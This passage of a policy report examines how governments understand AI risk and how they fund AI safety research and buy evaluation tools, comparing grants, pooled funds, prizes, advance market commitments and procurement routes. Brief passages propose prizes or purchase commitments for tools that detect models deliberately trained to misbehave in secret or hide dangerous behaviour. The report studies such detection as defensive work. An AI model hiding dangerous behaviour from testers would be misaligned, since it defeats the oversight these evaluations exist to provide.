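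Across both surveys, 52% of these officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI in their own jobs, and 30% felt adequately informed. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict. Because the figures combine both surveys, they don't show whether officials felt better informed in 2023 than in 2022. They do show that a clear majority of officials can support regulation even when most don't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

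The surveys are also more than three years old and include no state or federal officials. Hatz and colleagues asked about regulation and a list of policies, and 72% supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. But respondents give up nothing by supporting a rule, so their support is a much weaker commitment than voting to take money from something else.

Party differences are perhaps the most useful result for funding decisions. Republicans and Democrats expected broadly similar harms and benefits from AI, yet Democrats gave more support to most of the policies. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted regulation, compared with 75% and 43% a year earlier, halving the gap. So two officials can agree about the danger (p in the formula) and still disagree about what government should do, because they also differ over how well government action works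 (r) and what else it costs (C).

State governments have tried to fill the gap in knowledge by setting up committees to study AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 of the 50 states had done so and that 18 of these had published reports. The researchers scored how deeply each report discussed benefits and risks in different sectors, and compared the risks with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from academic literature. The reports discussed both benefits and risks but consistently gave more weight to benefits. Their discussion of risks tended to be brief and unspecific, and only partly matched the catalogue.

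The reports show what committees chose to publish, which may differ from what their members know. A state that hopes to attract AI companies has a reason to say little about the dangers. The researchers work mostly in human–computer interaction, the study of how people and technology affect each other. They fault the reports for treating risks in isolation from their social setting, but a specialist in biological weapons might have criticized the same reports for different omissions.

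Migineishvili and colleagues cite an earlier finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have taught legislators something that led them to act, but a legislature already inclined to regulate is also more likely to set up a committee. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

A survey of the public comes closer to separating knowledge from worry. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, and so were people who knew more about it. Because the statistical model included both factors, knowledge seems to be linked to support for regulation in a way that perceived risk doesn't fully explain. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made a difference.

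In an experiment within the survey, people chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or to companies, and worked at national or international level. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, and the preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky. Because the experiment randomised the proposals and not people's beliefs, it can't show that telling someone about a risk would change what they choose.

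Officials may not share the public's priorities. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than other respondents. Most senior officials would fit that description, though these respondents are not a sample of officials. If officials share these respondents' views, a government could know more about AI than its voters do and still give safety a lower priority than voters would.

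### Readiness in 24 countries

Government institutions can be better or worse prepared than the officials who run them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from non-military frontier AI. It scores them on 22 indicators in six areas, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical safety and evaluation, verifying compliance, and accountability.

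Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements on several of the indicators, including the ability to limit what AI systems can do once they are in use and the reporting of incidents and near misses. Such reporting matters for funding as well as for safety because it is the best evidence officials could have about p. Without it, they have to rely on news stories and intuition.

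The pattern is believable, since a government can create an AI council in weeks but needs years to build a team that can test models. The method can't show much more than that, because a country gets credit for a published law whether or not anyone enforces it, and none for work that it keeps secret. The EU AI Office, for example, has strong legal powers but few staff to use them. Because CAISI may no longer publish its assessments, an assessor working from public documents would probably underrate what the American government can do and has learned.

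Public documents also do not show whether officials understand the tests they pay for, or whether a minister changed a decision after reading the results. The report warns against using the assessment to rank countries. Its writing group came from Chinese institutions and the World Internet Conference itself. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, some of which develop the kind of AI that the report says governments should oversee. Other contributors came from British, French and German organisations, and a Cambridge researcher co-led the programme behind the report.

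### From warning to decision in 2026

The United States provides the best recent test of whether understanding the risk drives funding, because new information about AI arrived there suddenly. Until then, federal policy had been moving away from oversight. Migineishvili and colleagues recount that the Trump administration began dismantling its predecessor's AI rules, which it saw as barriers to innovation. It then proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected, and threatened to withhold federal money from states that held back AI's expansion.

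After Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 appeared in spring 2026, the White House set up its task force, CAISI signed testing agreements with three more companies, and the administration later imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. This was a marked change for an administration that had treated AI rules mainly as an obstacle. The timing suggests that the new models were a major reason for it, although the agreements may have been under negotiation before Mythos appeared.

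The funding response was much weaker. A little over a month after Mythos, House appropriators approved a cut to NIST's laboratory programmes. H.R. 9363 later left committee with a spending level for CAISI below the president's request, which predated the new models.

A task force needs no vote and costs little, whereas a budget increase takes months of negotiation even if everyone wants it, so the lack of an increase doesn't necessarily show that Congress failed to understand the risk. The executive branch is a fairer test, because it knew about the models early and could have moved several million dollars to CAISI within the year. IFP's breakdown of CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding shows no such transfer. The administration may have found money elsewhere since, but its most visible responses took little from other programmes.

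During the debate over H.R. 9363, Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. He was already convinced that the risk was serious, but he lacked a good estimate of what each further million would achieve, and no briefing on the dangers of AI would have given him one.

The division of labour in Congress explains the result better than party politics does. The members who had studied CAISI's work did not control the money, and the higher figure had support from both parties.

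The effect of lobbying on budgets is hard to separate from the effect of officials' understanding, because lobbyists often inform officials about the risk. Some of the organisations that wrote to House appropriators in April asking for more money for NIST and CAISI stood to gain from it, but a legislator who read their letter may still have learned something true about the risk. The House bill's figures don't show whether the letter helped. If CAISI's final amount rises, it will still be difficult to say how much of the increase came from the letter, from news coverage of Mythos or from anything CAISI's testers found.

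The export controls on Mythos and Fable raise the question of whether officials use the tests they have paid for. CAISI's tests of one model seem to have come only days before the decision, and Transformer found little sign that they influenced it. That doesn't prove officials ignored the tests. They may have received the results in a private briefing, or relied on intelligence reports and the developer's own tests. But a few days is very little time for testers to explain a complicated result and for officials to change a plan because of it.

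If the results made no difference, these tests removed none of the risk through government action, however good they were. They may still have helped the developer fix weaknesses, or CAISI may have learned something from them that it will use on the next model. But an official who expects the same thing to happen again has good reason to doubt the value of a larger testing budget, even if they consider the danger very serious. A rule that decision-makers must have the test results before they act could be worth more to that official than another round of tests, and it would cost very little.

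Other governments have given experts a clearer way to inform decisions. In the EU, a scientific panel advises the AI Office, and in Britain, regulators draw on UK AISI's work. The British government may have promised UK AISI more money because officials in London understand AI risk better than officials in Washington do. But some of that understanding probably came from the institute, which had been testing models inside government for about three years when ministers made the promise.

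## Which ways of funding safety research work, and how quickly?

Governments can take most of a year to decide who gets safety research funding. UK AISI named the winners of its largest grant fund, the Alignment Project, nearly seven months after launching it. At the median rate, the leader on Epoch's index would have changed about four times in that period.

The familiar way to fund research is an open call, in which anyone eligible can apply and reviewers pick the best proposals. Several donors can also pool their money behind one call. A government can instead give one manager a budget and wide discretion. It can also pay for results, through a prize or an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet.

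| Model | Who chooses the work | Who bears the cost of failure | When the money arrives | Lead time in one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-call grant | Reviewers and the funder | Mostly the funder | During the work | 9 to 13 months, announcement to award |
| Pooled fund | A shared panel, with some say for each donor | Mostly the donors | During the work | Nearly 7 months, launch to award |
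| Manager with discretion | One person or a small team | The funder | In stages, which the manager can stop | 6 weeks, first conversation to a private grant |
| Prize | The entrants | Entrants who lose | After results, sometimes partly before | 2 years, announcement to working tools |
| Advance market commitment | The suppliers | The suppliers | On delivery | Nearly 4 years, pledge to first vaccinations |

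The lead time for a grant ends before the work starts, whereas the lead time for a prize ends after the finalists have built something. A two-year prize can therefore deliver sooner than a grant that takes seven months to award and pays for two years of research.

### Open calls

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British government announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" AI safety, which focuses more on the systems AI might disrupt, such as hospitals, markets and power grids, than on the models themselves. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* set out a plan for about 20 exploratory grants, followed by a call for larger proposals. The first phase had £4 million for grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

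The grants were not especially fast, taking between nine and thirteen months from announcement to award. Applications opened in October, five months after the announcement, and closed on 26 November, according to the notice *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme*. UK AISI named the winners some time between February 2025, when it changed its name, and June 2025.

Part of the delay came from careful selection. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes how more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed those, and the institute chose 20. That is a lot of reviewing for £4 million, although consulting widely probably helped a young institute running its first grant scheme.

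The winners work on different problems. A team at Oxford is studying the safety of AI agents that operate computers, and the company Newton's Tree is working on how to oversee language models in clinics. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them, which could help produce the accident records that officials lack when they estimate risk.

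UK AISI expected results within 12 months of the awards, so most projects should have finished by now. It doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of all 20 projects that shows which ones produced something a regulator or hospital has used. A list of papers would help, but it wouldn't show whether the research would have happened without the grant.

The institute tried to go faster with its next scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025. The fund had enough money for at least 25 projects at the same £200,000 ceiling. In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government promised to announce winners within 12 weeks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists three steps: two to four weeks to judge a short expression of interest, about two weeks for the applicant to improve the proposal with one of the institute's researchers,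 and up to four more weeks for a decision. A good proposal could therefore get through in eight to ten weeks.

It is hard to check whether any did. The grant notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, lists a closing date of 1 August 2025 and a start date of 1 April 2026, nearly 13 months after the launch. But it also lists 1 April 2026 as the end date, so officials may have entered a placeholder. By August 2025, the institute was encouraging unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants to try the Alignment Project, which suggests it had at least begun making decisions.

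The US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its main open call for AI safety, in February 2023 and announced 11 awards, worth $10.9 million, about eight months later. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, supplied part of the money. The deadline for the second of the call's two rounds was in January 2024, before most of the models that now worry officials existed.

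NSF programme officers can also decide on EAGER and RAPID grants, which Kraprayoon wants NSF to use for AI security, without sending proposals to outside reviewers. The usual limits are $300,000 over two years for EAGER and $200,000 over one year for RAPID. These sums are close to UK AISI's £200,000 ceiling, so NSF could run something like the Challenge Fund without creating a new programme, provided its officers know enough about AI to choose proposals well.

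### The Alignment Project

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and remain under human control. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included the British and Canadian governments, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropies. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and others had joined, and the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase.

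Demand for funding far exceeded supply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, based in eight countries. It therefore funded under 7.5% of all applications, but 59% of those it shortlisted. If the 60 projects shared the full £27 million, the average grant was £450,000.

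Choosing in two stages saves applicants a lot of work. Suppose an expression of interest takes three working days and a full proposal takes 15 (both numbers are invented). If all 800 applicants had written full proposals, they would have spent 12,000 days. If all 800 had written expressions of interest and only the 101 shortlisted had written full proposals, they would have spent about 3,900.

The UK government originally planned to announce funding decisions for *The Alignment Project* within 14 to 16 weeks of its launch. Applications would close on 10 September 2025, the first assessment would finish a week later, full proposals would be due by 15 October, and decisions would follow between 5 and 19 November. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, 205 days after the launch and three months behind schedule.

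UK AISI hasn't explained the delay. One likely cause is that a week was far too short to assess 800 applications, particularly as nobody could have predicted the demand for a new fund. Ministers also made the announcement at the close of the AI Impact Summit in India, and may have delayed it until then. If so, some winners could have known earlier, and the decision would have taken less than 205 days.

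The time from the Alignment Project's launch to its awards understates how long the research takes to become useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months. Projects that started soon after the awards would therefore finish between 13 and 31 months after the launch, and turning a result into a test that UK AISI can run may take more time after that. A faster decision would help, but even an instant one would save less than seven months.

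Some of the funded ideas are a long way from use. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both parts work in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer a model towards safer behaviour. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check.

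Of the four Canadian projects, Bei Jiang's at the University of Alberta is the closest to what a testing institute needs. Jiang is studying how to estimate the rate of very rare failures in language models. If a tester runs a model n times and sees no failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, they would therefore need about three million runs without a failure. Better statistical methods could support such claims with fewer runs, and developers and governments could also apply them to future models.

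#### How the pool works

The "pool" is more like a shared application system than a single bank account. In *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), the Canadian research organisation CIFAR says it funds the four Canadian projects through its own programme, at $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's contribution. Some donors could also add their own scoring, and some accept applications from companies, which may receive equity investment instead of a grant.

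Pooling funds gives a small funder access to reviewers it could not assemble alone, and it saves researchers from applying to each donor separately. But donors often have different rules on who can apply, what they may publish and when they get paid. UK AISI told applicants that it would decide publication restrictions case by case. This is awkward for a public fund because research that can't be published is of little use to the rest of the field.

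The project had a UK AISI researcher review each expression of interest and help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, but that researcher did not sit on the final panel. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which proposals are chosen, although gifts from AI companies raise wider questions about independence. An industry levy could provide matching money without making the fund depend on donors' goodwill.

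Grant recipients carry some financial risk. The project normally pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported progress against milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A team spending £450,000 over a year has to cover about £37,500 a month before it is reimbursed. That is hard for two researchers who have just started a nonprofit, though easy for a large university. If a team fails to complete its work without a valid reason, the funders can stop paying or ask for some of the money back.

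If the idea turns out to be wrong, the funders bear the loss. In return for their money, they receive a final report and a free worldwide licence to use any intellectual property, which the recipient continues to own. A government can therefore use a tool it funded without buying a licence.

### The missing second round

In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect the same. In *The Alignment Project*, the institute later called a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely" and said it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason for the change, and no names, sums or dates for the other programmes.

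The people who ran the first round had begun to leave. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* on 15 June that researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent. It has since been renamed Resolution. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, who wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was returning to California for family reasons and would keep advising the institute.

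Losing those researchers would make a second round harder to run, since they advised applicants and judged proposals for the institute. But neither Irving nor Resolution gives the departures as the reason there hasn't been one. The institute may also have run short of money, or wanted to see the first projects' results before funding more. The additional £120 million the government promised in October could pay for a new fund many times over, though ministers haven't said how much will go to outside researchers.

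Whatever the reason, the gap hurts applicants who were rejected. UK AISI had told them they could revise their proposals and try again, and it gave no individual feedback to those who missed the shortlist. Someone who turned down another job to apply in the summer would have waited for a funding call that never opened. Researchers can plan more easily around a slow fund with reliable dates than around one that opens only once.

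Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that it took six weeks to go from the founders' first conversation with the private funder to confirmation of the grant. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, converting at $1.30 to the pound. Of the total, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs.

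The comparison is somewhat unfair to the British government, because Coefficient Giving was judging a single proposal from well-known researchers and didn't have to be fair to 800 applicants or answer to Parliament. An unknown mathematician with a good idea would probably have had a better chance in the open call. But the government could learn from how the $52 million is structured. A funder can commit quickly when it holds back part of the money until the recipient has shown it can use the funding.

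Resolution's founders also make a scientific argument for putting several lines of research in one large organisation. They point out in its launch announcement that groups which share ideas every six months will do so very few times if superintelligence arrives within a few years. They believe that theorists, engineers and a lot of computing power in one place will get further than small teams working separately. The Alignment Project instead backed 60 projects in fields as far apart as economics and cognitive science.

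Funding sixty scattered teams works better if most ideas fail for unrelated reasons, because trying more ideas gives more chances of finding one that works. But scattered teams will lose time if one team needs another's result before it can make progress. Resolution's founders admit that they may make it harder for others to hire experienced researchers, and that they don't plan to train people early in their careers. Resolution intends to pass on a small part of its grant to outside researchers, but far too little to replace a public fund.

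### Managers with wide discretion

Governments can gain some of a philanthropist's speed by letting one expert choose projects, move money between them and stop those that aren't working. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) works this way, as does Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which was modelled on it.

The main advantage of a manager over a panel that meets once for each call is that the manager can move money after the first awards. Suppose a funder supports ten projects at £1 million a year each. If it commits to two years, it spends £20 million whatever happens. If a manager can see after one year that six projects are failing, they can stop those and put their remaining £6 million into better ideas.

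The government still bears the loss when research fails, and it also takes the risk that the manager chooses projects badly. One manager's mistaken belief about AI can affect the whole programme, whereas the individual mistakes of 150 reviewers partly cancel out.

ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024. In the original design, an AI "gatekeeper" would check another system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and allow only those it could prove would stay within an agreed level of risk. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) and how to bring such systems into real organisations.

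A panel trying to please many reviewers might have rejected such an ambitious plan. The plan is difficult because a proof covers only the mathematical model, and a power grid is much easier to model than a society in which people try to misuse AI. If the approach works, it may work first on narrow engineering problems.

Outsiders will struggle to judge whether the £59 million was well spent, because Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act and a list of funded teams doesn't show which ones succeeded. ARIA's wide discretion makes independent evaluation more important, since there is no panel whose reasoning an auditor could examine.

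DARPA's programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, studied how to defend AI systems against inputs designed to fool them, such as an altered image. By the time it finished in 2024, it had helped produce an AI safety tool, open-source software that researchers can use to compare defences. But this took about five years, and much of the work began on image recognition, before chatbots were widely used.

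The agency has since opened two more programmes. AI Quantified, from 2024, looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will and won't work, and SABER, from 2025, aims to build a team that attacks military AI to find its weaknesses. Both matter for safety, but the armed forces decide DARPA's goals, and a method for protecting a battlefield drone may not help CAISI test a chatbot.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week before Britain launched the Alignment Project. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA, with CAISI and NSF, lead a programme on understanding AI models' inner workings, controlling AI systems and making them harder to attack. The plan gave no budget or start date, so it is hard to tell whether anything these agencies have funded since counts as a response.

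### Prizes

With a prize, the government describes the result it wants and lets competitors decide how to achieve it. A pure prize pays nothing to teams that fail, which protects the taxpayer but keeps out teams without savings or investors. If 20 equally good teams compete for a single $4 million prize, each can expect $200,000 on average, so a team that needs $1 million to compete should not enter unless it also values the publicity.

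DARPA dealt with this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. It announced the contest in August 2023 and named the winners in August 2025. It spread $29.5 million over three stages:

- $7 million to seven small businesses, to help them take part;
- $14 million to the seven teams that reached the final;
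- $8.5 million to the top three, of which the winner, Team Atlanta, received $4 million.

DARPA therefore paid out over 70% of the money before the final result. The first $7 million worked much like a grant, and the next $14 million rewarded a semifinal performance that was still fairly weak. DARPA accepted some risk of failure in return for a stronger field of competitors.

The results are unusually easy to measure because DARPA planted 63 flaws in real software before the final. The seven systems together found 54 of these (86%), up from 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal a year earlier, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted. The finalists agreed to open-source their systems, and DARPA set aside more money to help people use them on important infrastructure.

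Some of the improvement probably came from better AI models, which the contestants would have had anyway. The contest also doesn't show how many organisations still use the tools. Neither the tools nor the British cyber schemes announced in October test AI models.

The scoring method could still be useful for AI safety. A government could train several models to misbehave in secret, mix them with ordinary ones and offer a prize to the team whose tool identifies the most. The judges would know the right answers, as DARPA did. But a tool might learn to spot the marks left by deliberate training and miss a model that became dangerous by accident. The 18 real flaws partly addressed this problem for DARPA, but no one has a comparable list of AI models known to be secretly dangerous.

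Prizes suit problems that many teams could plausibly solve and that a judge can score with little effort. They are a poor choice for the Alignment Project's early theoretical work, where a useful result might be a better definition of the problem.

### Promising to buy a tool that doesn't exist

Unlike a prize, an advance market commitment pays for use as well as invention. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in February 2007 to supply poor countries with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers would receive $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply if they agreed to sell the rest for no more than $3.50.

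The first country began vaccinating under the scheme in December 2010, nearly four years after the pledge. Pfizer's predecessor had sold an earlier pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, and improved versions were far along in development by 2007, so the commitment mainly tested whether buyers could persuade companies to produce enough of a nearly finished product. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder found that the pneumococcal vaccine reached poor countries several years faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such scheme. They treat the comparison as suggestive because the vaccines differed in other ways.

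No government appears to have tried this for an AI evaluation tool, so the following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a government wants a tool that can tell whether an AI model is hiding dangerous behaviour. A company would need to spend D = £3 million on development, with a chance s = 0.5 of success. Each use of the tool would cost the company k = £50,000 in computing power and staff, and the government promises to buy Q = 40 uses. The lowest price P at which the company breaks even on average is

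P = k + D / (s × Q)

which comes to £200,000 per use. The government pays £8 million if the tool works and nothing if it doesn't, an average of £4 million.

A grant would have the same average cost. The government would pay £3 million for development whether or not the tool worked, and another £2 million to use it 40 times if it did. The commitment therefore moves the risk to the company without reducing the average cost. In practice, the company would want to be paid for taking that risk. If it required a 20% return on its £3 million, the price per use would rise to £230,000 and the average cost to £4.6 million.

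The extra £600,000 could still be good value if companies know better than officials which approach will work. A commitment also gives companies a reason to abandon a bad idea early, which a grant recipient paid by the month may lack. But a university team or a small nonprofit can't usually spend £3 million on a 50% chance of being paid, so it would favour large companies, some of which build the models that the tool would test.

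If new models make the tool obsolete after 20 uses and the government stops buying, the company has to recover its costs from half as many sales, so the break-even price rises to £350,000. The government could guarantee payment for all 40 uses, but it would risk paying for an obsolete test.

#### Writing the specification

The pneumococcal scheme relied on a fairly precise description of the product. The World Health Organization's specification required a vaccine to protect against three named types of the bacterium and cover at least 60% of those causing serious disease in the target region. Scientists knew how to check both conditions. Nobody can yet describe a deceptive AI model that precisely, especially one that developers will train two years from now.

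The government could define success by how well a tool detects deliberately sabotaged models, the same kind that would suit a prize. If the promise required a tool to identify at least 27 of 30 sabotaged models, or 90%, a tool that detects 90% of such models in general would fail about 35% of the time by chance, and one that detects only 80% would pass about 12% of the time.

That uncertainty raises the price. A company that expects to build a tool of exactly the required quality would have a 32% chance of being paid, down from 50%, and its break-even price would rise from £200,000 to about £280,000. A larger trial would be fairer, but someone has to make the extra models and keep them secret. The trial would also need a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a tool that flags every model would pass with a perfect score.

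The government could instead leave the specification loose and let a panel of experts decide, when the tool is delivered, whether it is good enough for the models then in use. This avoids buying something obsolete, but a company would be investing £3 million without knowing how the panel will judge its tool. If officials can describe exactly what they need, and suppliers already know how to make it, an ordinary contract is simpler.

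The approach seems to best suit tools that will change little as models improve, such as secure equipment that lets a tester examine a model without copying it. Officials could specify what the equipment must prevent, hire specialists to try to break it, and expect to use it for years. As with the vaccine, the promise would mainly help a nearly finished product reach more users.

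## Which procurement routes are fast enough for AI evaluation tools?

A competitive purchase is unlikely to give a government a new test for a particular model while that model is still the best available. Recent competitions for AI and cloud contracts in Britain and the EU have taken three to six months from launch to first award, not counting the time needed to get the money through the budget. At the median rate, the top place on Epoch's index changes two to four times in those three to six months. A government can still be ready for a new model if it already has a supplier under contract and can tell that supplier what to test next. Officials should therefore judge a route by how soon it gets them a supplier and how easily they can redirect the work afterwards.

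### Why ordinary tendering fits badly

In an ordinary tender, a public body describes what it wants, advertises, scores the bids and signs a contract with the winner. The description lets bidders price the same work. A fleet of vans is easy to describe, but officials buying an AI evaluation may have to describe a test of an ability that no model has shown yet.

A narrow description of the tool soon goes out of date, but a vague one makes bids hard to compare and lets the winner get paid for delivering very little. British and EU law limit how far a buyer can change a contract without holding a new competition, so the two sides can't simply rewrite it later.

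Agencies can get around this by paying for people's time. In September 2025, NIST ordered cybersecurity evaluation tasks for frontier models from Analygence, a small Maryland company, for up to $2.1 million over a year. HigherGov (2025), a database of federal purchases, lists this as a labour-hours order, meaning NIST pays agreed rates for the hours worked. NIST can then steer the work as models change, but it carries more of the risk, because it pays for the hours even if the tasks are too easy. About three months into the order, it had committed $813,700, which left it free to spend less than the maximum.

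Governments also have few suppliers to choose from. SecureBio (2026), an organisation that studies biological threats, describes its contract with the EU AI Office as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. SaferAI, a partner in the same EU contract, also received about £64,000 from the British government in October 2025 to review UK AISI's risk assessment methods. Officials cited technical grounds for awarding that contract without competition, according to *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Governments save time by hiring organisations that have done similar work elsewhere, but a flaw in one supplier's biology test could mislead officials in both Washington and Brussels.

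Many of these suppliers are small, so paperwork can keep them out. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, advises organisations with fewer than 15 people to bid with a partner and says any bidder should have at least one significant past project. These are rules of thumb from someone who works for a company that helps others bid, but they suggest why a good two-person research team might not apply.

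### Open tenders and approved suppliers

Any qualified supplier can bid in an open tender, and the law doesn't require the process to take long. Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets a buyer close an electronic tender after 25 days if it publishes all the documents at the start. After announcing the winner, the buyer must wait eight working days before signing the contract. Most of the delay comes from writing the tender and judging the bids. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2023 that EU buyers took an average of 96 days to award a contract in 2021, up from 63 in 2011.

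A framework agreement lets a buyer do some of this work in advance. The buyer runs one competition to choose a group of suppliers and settle the general terms, then places orders with them, often after a smaller contest. NIST bought its cyber tasks through an existing arrangement for cybersecurity and privacy support. It received only two bids, perhaps because it had chosen those suppliers for a broader purpose than testing AI.

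Britain's dynamic markets also consist of approved suppliers, but new ones can join at any time, which is useful in a field where the best supplier may be only a year old. UK AISI used an older version, the government's dynamic purchasing system for AI, to find a partner to evaluate models' cyber and autonomous abilities. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), AISI received 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. Rethink Priorities UK won and signed the contract on 1 July 2025. Officials first estimated its value at £2.5 million, but the final value was £5 million. British buyers can keep using systems set up under the old law until February 2029 at the latest.

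Approving suppliers in advance saves time only for a government that buys often. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a framework takes nine months to set up and each order under it takes two months, while an open tender takes six. The first order then takes 11 months, nearly twice as long as a tender, but three orders placed one after another take 15 months in total, compared with 18 for three tenders.

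Approving suppliers in advance saves time, but a complicated selection process can cancel out the savings. The European Commission opened a €180 million purchase of cloud services in October 2025 and chose four providers in April 2026, according to ITPro's *European Commission awards digital sovereignty contracts, backs Google Cloud involvement*. It used a dynamic purchasing system, which approves suppliers in advance, yet the purchase took about as long as its open tender for AI evaluators. The cloud purchase was 20 times larger, and The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system* reports that one of its two scores had 48 criteria.

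### Buying what doesn't exist yet

Britain's competitive flexible procedure lets the buyer design its own stages. The buyer could ask for short outlines, pick five suppliers, have each one test the same model, and then negotiate with the best two. The law normally gives suppliers at least 25 days to apply and at least another 25 to bid, or 10 days for each if the need is urgent. Officials would learn more from a trial on a real model than from a written promise, but unpaid trials would discourage small suppliers.

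Buyers can also avoid most of the Act's rules by using its exemption for research and development services. The British government did so for up to eight contracts to develop AI tutoring tools, according to Stotles' *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*. The exemption suits developing a new kind of test better than routinely ordering more test questions, which may involve no research.

Small research competitions can be quick. In October 2024, HMGCC Co-Creation (2024), a British national security programme, gave applicants five weeks to propose ways to test whether AI could replace human penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses. The projects would last 12 weeks and cost up to £60,000 for each of two strands of work. If officials chose the winners within a month, the government could have had an answer about five months after the competition opened.

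Larger research competitions take longer. In a UK government competition on military testing, bids closed on 20 January 2026 and officials aimed to start contracts in April (*Delivering Future Advantage Through Testing and Evaluation*). In another, on countering drones, bids closed on 31 March and officials aimed to start contracts in early August (*Competition Document*). Contracts may have started later than these targets.

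EU buyers have two procedures for products that suppliers have not yet developed. In one of them, pre-commercial procurement, several suppliers work on the same problem in phases, from design to prototype to field trial, and the buyer drops the weaker ones along the way. This procedure relies on the exemption for research services in the EU's 2014 procurement directive. Suppliers normally keep the intellectual property, and a buyer that wants the finished product must hold a new competition.

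The 2014 directive allows innovation partnerships, which cover both development and purchase. The buyer and supplier agree in advance on the product's minimum performance and maximum cost, and the buyer can stop after any phase. This avoids a second competition, but officials again have to say early on what a good AI test would look like. The Commission has announced plans to revise the directive, but any new rules would not apply for some time.

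The US has more flexible options, mainly in defence. An "other transaction" is an agreement outside most federal procurement rules, so a company can negotiate terms on intellectual property and accounting that an ordinary contract might not allow. An agency needs authority from Congress to use one, and the Defense Department has permanent authority to use them for prototypes. If the department held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeded, it can move to production without holding a second competition. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the department to favour these agreements and commercial purchases.

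The department often finds companies for them through a commercial solutions opening. Officials publish a problem, companies reply with short pitches, and only the most promising write full proposals. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, aims to make awards 60 to 90 days after publishing a problem. Permanent law also lets the department use these openings for ordinary contracts.

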